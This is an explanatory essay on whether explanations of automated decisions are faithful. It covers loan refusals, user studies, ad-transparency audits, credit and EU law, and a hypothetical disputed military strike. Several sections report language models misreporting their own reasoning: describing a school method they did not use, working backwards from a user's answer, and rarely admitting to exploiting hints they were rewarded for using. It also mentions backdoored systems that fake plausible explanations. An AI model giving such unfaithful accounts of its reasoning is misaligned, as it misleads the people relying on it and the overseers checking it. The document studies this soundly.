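Nearly all the participants in these experiments judged someone else's case, or a headline, a song or a maze, and none was a refused applicant reading about her own loan. The experiments therefore did not measure the consequences that matter most to her, such as whether she changes the wrong thing before reapplying or drops a complaint that would have succeeded. She has more reason than an online volunteer to read the refusal letter carefully. She may also be upset or short of money, and she sees one decision, while Correll and colleagues' participants saw eight.

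Role-play is an imperfect substitute for studying real patients. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* had 80 psychology undergraduates play patients whom a simulated AI first misdiagnosed with irritable bowel syndrome and later correctly diagnosed with coeliac disease. The students were told to say they were in pain. A real patient who had been in pain for weeks might doubt the first diagnosis much sooner, however well the AI explained it.

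This research also includes few professionals. Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students had some knowledge of bail but were not judges, and Fan and colleagues tested no doctors or lawyers at work. None of these experiments included bank supervisors or other regulators, who read explanations of a whole system and can ask for more. Expertise may not protect such readers. Fan and colleagues' participants did better when they drew on their own knowledge, but Danry and colleagues' self-described experts did slightly worse on false headlines. An experienced lender can recognise a sensible reason for refusing a loan without knowing how a particular model works, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation could still mislead them.

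Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they don't show whether, over months of use, people learn to discount bad explanations or stop reading explanations altogether. Counterfactual explanations have received little attention. In one study from the medical imaging review, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred them to LIME for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but these preferences don't show how the explanations affected people's decisions.

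Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's practical value by the difference it makes to people's decisions. A lender could do this by randomly assigning applicants different kinds of letter and running its model on their next applications. If one kind of letter led more people to make changes that didn't affect the model's output, the lender would know that the letter was misleading them, whatever they thought of it.

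## Language models that explain their own answers

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a large language model, which reads the woman's application, refuses it and writes the letter. Unlike LIME and SHAP, which test a model on altered inputs, a language model can write "your debts were the main reason" without testing anything. If the bank asked it to score every factor, it could make up the scores too.

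A language model can write reasons for its own answers, but developers mostly train it to write text that people approve of. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) explain that these models first learn from an enormous range of human writing, and that developers then train them further on people's feedback. Both stages help a model produce reasons that sound right to people, but neither directly checks those reasons against the model's own computation. Agarwal and colleagues worry that demand for user-friendly products favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Researchers still often accept written reasoning as an explanation. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 16 of 42 medical AI papers presented it as a way to interpret a model.

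A language model can write its reasons before or after its answer. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. Reasoning written first, called the chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, while a justification written afterwards cannot. The chain of thought may still be no more faithful than a later justification, because the model may already be likely to give a particular answer when it starts writing and then produce steps that lead there.

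### How a model added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares a model's explanation with its internal computation, using a method that finds which internal features contribute to each word the model writes. The researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95.

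When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This was not how the model had done the sum. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. The false explanation does little harm here, because both methods give 95, but a reader who believed it would expect the wrong kinds of mistakes from the model.

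Reasoning written before an answer can be false too. In another test, the model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it could not calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had got 4. The model gave 0.8 as the cosine, and its internal features showed that it had chosen this number by working backwards from the user's answer, so that multiplying by 5 would give 4. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal computation.

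The method shows only a fraction of what happens inside the model, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Interpreting the result for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours, so a bank could not check every letter this way. Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral, and proposed that the models add by manipulating those spirals.

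### The hint test

Most measurements of faithfulness in language models use a hint whose effect the researchers can observe, rather than examining the model's internals. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses this kind of test.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
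3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The share of cases in which it does is the faithfulness rate.

A bank could run a similar test on its own system by changing "Mr" to "Ms" on an application. If the decision changed, the bank could then check whether the written reasons mentioned gender.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then leaned towards (A) on new questions, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. With the options in one order, the model said it was plausible because throw-ins are common in football. With the order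 reversed, it said the sentence was implausible because midfielders like Silva don't usually take them. Someone who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that the order of the options mattered.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily more faithful. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

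Similar failures occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that models sometimes answered "yes" both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, to "Is Y bigger than X?", and gave a superficially coherent argument each time.

### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

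These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young used two methods. In the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
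|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data give this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Faithfulness scores depend on how explanations are judged. If a chain of thought notes a professor's opinion and then argues for the professor's option on other grounds, a keyword search would find the opinion mentioned, but a judge may decide that the explanation hides its influence. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single figure. The wording of the hints also affects the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice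 the rate that Chen and colleagues had found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The early figures of 25% and 39% therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

An applicant would usually see only the final response, which discloses much less than the chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

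Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 open-weight models, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them information about the user's views. This information came from the user's message or from a software tool, as it would if the model had searched the user's email. It either stated the user's preference outright or consisted of material, such as emails, from which the model could infer it.

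They used a stricter standard than Young's. The chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the user, not merely mention the user's views. All 15 models met this standard less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference between the tool and user conditions was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A bank's system would probably retrieve an applicant's records through a tool, the condition in which the models met the standard less often.

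Asking for more disclosure did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to explain how it had shaped the answer. They then compared how often models followed the user's preference without disclosing it when the information came from a tool and when it came from the user. With these instructions, the gap between the two rates narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because undisclosed tailoring became more common when the information came from the user.

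The test becomes less useful if models stop following hints. The LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models did, and in some settings hardly at all. The post nevertheless argues that the tests still mostly work.

### What an omitted hint proves

A model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case its explanation is not wrong to omit the hint. Suppose any small edit to a question made a model change 6% of its answers, and the new answers were spread evenly among the other three options. About 2% of all its answers would then move to the hinted option by chance. In Young's experiment, the hints moved an average of 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the changes.

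Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a stronger objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that a short text cannot include everything that influenced a model, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. Replacing each of these with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so at least some of the reasoning had contributed to the answer.

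Researchers also gave the models reasoning that had been written under the influence of a professor's hint, but removed the hint itself. The models still became more likely to give the hinted answer, so the reasoning text carried part of the hint's influence. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that a hint might do this by slightly biasing many small choices in the reasoning. Each step could then look reasonable, and a reader might not find a logical error.

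If a model omits a hint only for lack of space, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated many explanations for each question. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely helped with less conspicuous hints, such as black squares that marked an option. The language model that judged these explanations was unreliable. When it reported a mention, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The three-dots test result held up when the researchers kept only explanations that contained no words from the hint, but the 90% figure depends on that judge.

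The objection is a good reason not to call a chain of thought a fabrication just because it omits a factor that affected the answer. It helps the woman who was refused much less, because she receives one letter, not sixteen. If gender changed the decision and the letter lists only her debts, the letter will mislead her whether the explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

### When the answer depends on the written steps

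People often need paper to multiply two large numbers, and what they write down is then good evidence of how they did it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, applies this idea to language models in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long calculations and plans, not as a full account of its reasoning.

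Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models depend more on the scratchpad for harder tasks. They took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the model depended on its written steps, the error should have led to a wrong answer.

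| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, so its written steps had little effect on the result. On hard multi-step arithmetic, changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on school mathematics. Human checkers disagreed with some of the classifications on the hard problems, but the pattern remained. The same pattern appeared in a second small model and was weaker in a third model trained specifically to reason.

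These results show that written steps can determine an answer, but not that the steps reveal everything else that influenced it. A model's answer might depend on every line of its reasoning even if a hint led the model to write those lines. Many lending decisions may also be closer to the easy tasks. A language model can probably approve or reject an applicant based on a dozen facts without writing anything down, so its written reasons may have played no part in the decision.

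### Whether explanations predict what a model will do

A faithful explanation should help its reader predict how the model would treat a slightly different case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike the hint test, this test remains useful when models ignore hints.

In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would decide about a real patient who differed in one or two details. They made each prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

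$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. If accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, for example, the gain would be 25%, because the explanation removed a quarter of the errors.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not guess.

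However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Such cases did not generally involve protected characteristics, though. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common after a change in education or occupation, but not in sex or race.

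Explanations seem to help in predicting a model's answers about equally whether the model writes them before or after answering. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared chains of thought with justifications that older models wrote after answering. Two language models acted as predictors. The weaker one's accuracy rose by 30.2 percentage points with a chain of thought and by 31.5 with a later justification, while the stronger one's rose by 14.9 and 15.6. Human readers also predicted the answers better when they had an explanation.

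Causes that neither the model nor the reader would think of are harder to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then test possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a line of code that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. In reasoning models, Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the full chain of thought. A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost one or two dollars, so a bank could afford to check the reasons in its letters this way.

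## Explanations given to the public in deployed systems, and what the law requires

Companies already explain automated decisions to the public, and researchers have compared some of these explanations with what the systems did. The best evidence comes from social media, because a researcher can buy an advertisement and also receive it as a user.

### Facebook's reasons for showing an advertisement

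A button on each Facebook advertisement tells users why they are seeing the advertisement. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, tested these explanations. They had 35 volunteers install a browser extension, which collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations. The researchers then ran 135 advertising campaigns aimed at the same volunteers, of which 96 reached at least one volunteer and produced 254 explanations. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria, they knew what a complete explanation of these advertisements would contain.

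A typical explanation gave one reason, for instance that the advertiser wanted to reach people interested in electronic music. It then listed other reasons that might apply, such as the user's age and location.

In 79 experiments the researchers used two or three criteria, and the volunteers who saw the advertisements met all of them. Facebook's explanation never gave more than one. If the criteria were of the same type, Facebook gave the one that matched the most users. The explanation for an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would mention only video games. If the types differed, Facebook chose demographic facts over interests, interests over the advertiser's own contact lists, and contact lists over behaviour. *Facebook's transparency efforts hide key reasons for showing ads*, an article in The Conversation by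 one of the researchers, describes an advertisement they targeted at particular people by email address, with "Photography" and "Facebook" as secondary criteria. The explanation left out the email list.

An advertiser could exploit this to hide a sensitive criterion. It could add another criterion of the same type that almost everyone meets, and Facebook would probably show users the harmless one. The advertiser would then deceive users through an explanation that Facebook wrote. According to Quartz's *"Why am I seeing this ad" explanations on Facebook are incomplete*, Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers when it reviews advertisements before publication.

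Some explanations also suggested reasons that did not exist. In 65 experiments the researchers specified no location, yet every explanation said the advertiser may want to reach people in the user's location. Andreou and colleagues suspect that Facebook's software filled in the location automatically, and do not think the company meant to mislead anyone. The statement is not strictly false because it says "may", but many readers would take it as a real reason.

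The volunteers were mostly colleagues and relatives of the researchers, so the study can't show how often Facebook's explanations mislead ordinary users. The researchers also could not observe how Facebook chose among the advertisements whose criteria a user met, a choice that depends on an auction and on Facebook's own predictions. The study does show that the explanations were incomplete by design. They covered the advertiser's choices but not Facebook's.

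That omission matters more now that AI does more of the targeting. Meta, Facebook's owner, offers tools that find an audience without detailed criteria from the advertiser. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 people in early 2024. Some were for local services, such as houses for sale in a particular town. For 67% of these, the explanation gave only generic facts, such as being an adult in the United States. Such an explanation may accurately list everything the advertiser asked for and still tell the user almost nothing about why she saw the advertisement. Castleman and Korolova think AI targeting is the likely cause, but they could not see which advertisements had used it.

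They also asked some participants to use Facebook's "See less" setting for advertisements about parenting or weight control. The share of such advertisements did not fall significantly more for these participants than for those who did not change the setting. Most explanations for the related advertisements that still appeared were also generic, so they gave users no hint about what else to change.

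### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

TikTok also explains why it recommends particular videos. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) checked these explanations in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, using automated accounts whose entire history they controlled. One account had never commented on anything, yet for 34% of the videos it received, TikTok's explanation included "You commented on similar videos".

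This is a more serious fault than Facebook's omissions, because the statement was false and the researchers could prove it. With this method, however, researchers can only identify reasons that contradict the account's history. They cannot confirm that a possible reason was the real one. Mousavi and colleagues found that TikTok always included some general reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". That could be true of a video without having influenced TikTok's choice, and only someone with access to the recommendation system could determine whether it had.

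The 34% figure may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and that their findings did not stay valid for long. A newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), used cloned accounts to study the mobile app, but it tested TikTok's user controls, not its explanations.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommendation systems. For each advertisement, they must also give users meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who would see it. A platform could comply with the first rule by publishing an accurate general description and still give a false reason for recommending a particular video. The largest platforms must also pay for yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission imposed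 its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025. The fine was for misleading verification badges, a deficient advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access, not for false explanations of recommendations.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to explain refusals long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Lenders usually take these reasons from a standard list of reason codes, such as "length of employment" or "excessive obligations in relation to income".

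With a traditional scorecard, the lender awards points for each factor and refuses anyone whose total is too low. To find the reasons, it compares the applicant's points on each factor with a reference group's. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several methods and describes two. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the woman the bank refused scored 45:

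| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Debt | 15 | 28 | 30 |
| Time in job | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Total | 45 | 85 | 70 |

She falls furthest short on income (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants, but on debt (by 15) when compared with those who just passed. The bank may lawfully list either first, and it doesn't have to tell her in the letter which comparison it made. The choice of baseline creates the same ambiguity in SHAP, but here it arises even though the scorecard is an interpretable model.

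The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and it does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against her. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted heavily against her, the letter must mention it.

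A complex model has no points to compare, so a lender may use a post-hoc method such as SHAP to select the reason codes. Any error the method makes then appears in the letter. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The Bureau added in a 2023 circular that a lender may not choose the closest item on the official sample form if that item is not the actual reason.

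The Bureau can easily withdraw guidance, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 documents at once. But the duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on which circulars remain in force.

### Whether European law requires a true explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

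A mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that CK's credit score was in fact good. When CK asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed the score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was insufficient, but the company supplied nothing more, and the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that.

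A second Austrian court then asked an expert what CK would need. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

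The CJEU held that a person can demand a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports. It did not require companies to hand over their algorithms. The explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

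The word "actually" matters most for misleading explanations, because a company that explains a fair-looking substitute for its model, as in fairwashing, describes a procedure it did not apply. It is less clear whether a list of numbers from LIME or SHAP describes the principles applied, and a court would have to decide. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, but such a counterfactual explanation can still mislead by omission.

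The ruling does less to help her verify the explanation she receives. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025), a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must disclose the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides what she may see. She therefore has to trust an explanation that the court or authority can check.

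Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions made with human involvement, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The article does not explicitly require explanations to be accurate, though a court would be very unlikely to consider a false explanation meaningful.

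Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. The proposed postponement covered the rules that define a high-risk system but not Article 86, so it would be unclear whether anyone could use the right before the definition took effect.

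Regulators have begun to punish companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing and did not give them adequate reasons when they asked why. This failure is much easier to prove than a false explanation, because the authority only has to read the reply. To show that a detailed and plausible reply was false, it would have to examine the model.

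### The argument from opposed interests

Legal duties like these assume that an explanation can help someone challenge the organisation that wrote it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations cannot do this. Their argument has six steps:

1. The provider and the recipient usually have opposed interests where the law calls for explanations. The bank wants its refusal to stand, and the applicant may want to overturn it. By contrast, a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it.
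2. An explanation can justify trust, support a challenge or help someone do better next time only if it is true.
3. A complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision. Each method measures something different, and no principle determines which one is right.
4. The provider controls the choices that shape the explanation, namely the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself.
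5. The provider can therefore select a convenient explanation without falsifying anything, and an examiner has no correct explanation to compare it with.
6. To check even that an explanation is consistent with the model, an examiner must be able to query the model. But then she can test the decisions directly and ignore the explanation.

They conclude that such explanations are pointless at best, and at worst harmful because they can persuade people that an arbitrary decision was objective and justified.

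Their experiments support the fourth step. On German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosted model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain their decisions differently even where they agreed. These results did not require the deliberate attacks that researchers have used to fool LIME and SHAP.

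The third and fifth steps are weaker than they seem. A decision can have many true explanations, but other explanations of it can still be false, and an examiner who can query the model can check whether a counterfactual is true. The bank's freedom is mostly in choosing which true explanation to give, and a rule that fixed the method and the ranking in advance would reduce that freedom.

The sixth step holds for an examiner but not for the applicant, who cannot query the model and may have only the letter. Even the first step depends on circumstances. Bordt and colleagues observe that someone who expects to keep giving explanations has a reason to be truthful, because they could lose trust later if they lie. This reason applies more to a bank's dealings with its supervisor, which last for decades, than to its dealings with a refused applicant, whom it may never deal with again.

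Bordt and colleagues want legislators to state what an explanation is for, and to ask whether something else, such as an independent test for discrimination, would serve that purpose better. If the law does require an explanation of each decision, they think organisations will have to use interpretable models. They knew of no research on whether interpretable models remain reliable when the provider has a reason to mislead. The scorecard example suggests that the provider would keep some discretion.

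### What a refused applicant can dispute

Even an honest explanation may not give the applicant a winning argument. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes her circumstances, from contestation, in which she argues that the decision was wrong. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. She might take this seemingly absurd result as proof that the bank's model is faulty.

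When a LIME explanation of a bank's model conflicts with a loan applicant's intuition, the conflict provably establishes only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case, even if her intuition is correct and LIME describes the model closely enough. The bank may still be right about her. Counterfactuals and anchors can show a little more, that the model makes a wrong decision about someone like her, but they cannot show that its decision about her is wrong. Intuitions can also be mistaken. For example, a model that refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an otherwise identical 18-year-old can look inconsistent, but the 17-year-old cannot legally take out a loan.

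Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a bank by its own standards:

- **Equally good models disagree about her.** The bank could train 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as a random seed. If 35 approve her and 65 refuse her, then at least 35 of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct.
- **The bank has a fact wrong.** It may have recorded somebody else's court judgment under her name. If she can prove the error and the model approves the corrected application, the refusal has lost its basis.
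- **The bank ignored something important.** A student whom software accuses of cheating could produce early drafts of her essay, which the software never considered.

The second kind is the most straightforward. The first needs care, because 35% is a minimum error rate for the bank's way of choosing a model, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. Still, the outcome depended partly on luck, which is a reasonable ground for asking a person to review the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

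None of the three is a standard post-hoc explanation, but an explanation can help a person find them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* defended counterfactuals partly because they could help people contest decisions. If the bank writes that it refused her because of two missed payments, and she has never missed one, she knows what to dispute. A bare code such as "payment history" would be less useful, because she still would not know what the bank believes.

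Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, accept only part of this defence. They conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. An applicant who is told "You would have been approved with €5,000 more income" cannot tell from this that the bank recorded her income as €5,000 too low. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. She could then enter her correct income, or change her gender, and see whether the decision changed. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. Ten questions would not be enough to audit the model, but she could test the reason given in her letter, and the bank would not know in advance what she would ask.

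CK's case supports the view that even a poor explanation can be worth having. The company's disclosure did not explain the refusal, but CK could see, without knowing anything about the model, that a good score was inconsistent with being refused a €10 contract. A more plausible explanation might have ended the matter. More than five years passed between the first Austrian court's decision and the CJEU's, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) warns that a right to an explanation puts the main burden on individuals, that very few of them use such rights, and that any remedy often comes too late for the person who asked.

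## Explanations offered as evidence between states

When one government explains to another what its AI system did, there is often no higher authority that both accept, and each may expect the other to lie. An applicant refused by a bank, by contrast, can complain to a regulator or court with power over the bank.

A government might explain its own AI system to justify an attack the system recommended, or to reassure a rival that the system is harmless. Like the bank, the government controls the model and wants the model to look good. A government can also use an AI system to accuse another state, for example of secretly testing a nuclear weapon, and explain the finding to persuade others. The accuser then controls the model, but the accused state knows what happened and may have reasons to hide it.

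### Vasile's case for explanations in diplomacy

In *Forging Digital Trust Across Borders*, Vasile (2025) argues that explanations could let states that distrust each other verify each other's AI systems without full disclosure. Vasile says states avoid joint AI projects because a black box from another country might contain hidden functions, steal their data or reflect values they reject. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals would let a state examine a partner's model without seeing its source code or training data. For example, an ally could feed a targeting system 10,000 images of friendly, neutral and hostile forces and check which pixels the system relied on. In a negotiation, a delegation's data scientist could go through a SHAP chart with the other side instead of asking them to accept a promise.

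Vasile's cases are all hypothetical, and in some Vasile expects more from the methods than they can deliver. Suppose a country trains the targeting system to fail whenever it detects a secret radio signal. The system would behave normally on all 10,000 images, so its explanations would look normal too. The ally would discover the hidden function only if it happened to try that signal.

In another case, an American drone recommends a tank as a target to a German commander, citing a 99% visual match, a 95% match in heat signature, an 88% match in intercepted signals, and no sign of friendly signals. Vasile thinks the commander could trust this and act on it. But these confidence scores don't show how the system combined them or whether it used all of them.

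Vasile recognises that a capable state could cheat by building a malicious system that also generates a plausible, fake explanation, and calls this the most dangerous limitation of the approach. Researchers have already shown with small models that a system can give LIME and SHAP misleading answers. Vasile concludes that explanations are necessary but not sufficient for high-stakes cooperation, and that other states would need the expertise to verify the explanation method itself.

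The approach assumes that the state explains the model it really uses, that the explanation is faithful, that the other side can query the model freely, and that that side's officials can interpret the result. All four assumptions could fail in a dispute over an attack.

### A disputed strike

Suppose State A destroys a lorry in a border district of State B. State B protests that the lorry was carrying irrigation pipes. State A replies that its AI system identified a rocket launcher and publishes a SHAP chart to prove it. The chart attributes the identification entirely to the shape of the load and gives the lorry's location a value of zero.

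Every number in that chart could be correct. Suppose the system scores lorries as follows, and State A attacks anything that scores above 0.80:

| Where the lorry is | Ordinary load | Long tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in State B | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| In the border district | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A lorry with the same pipes would have been safe anywhere else in the country. SHAP reflects this if State A's baseline is an ordinary lorry elsewhere. The load then adds 0.10 if it is counted first and 0.40 if it is counted second, averaging 0.25, while the district adds 0.40 or 0.70, averaging 0.55. But if the baseline is an ordinary lorry in the same district, the load gets 0.40 and the district gets zero, because both lorries are in the same place.

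State A can therefore publish a correct chart that hides what State B most wants to know, which is that the system treats everyone in the district as suspicious. An analyst could also choose this baseline innocently, since comparing a lorry with nearby traffic seems sensible.

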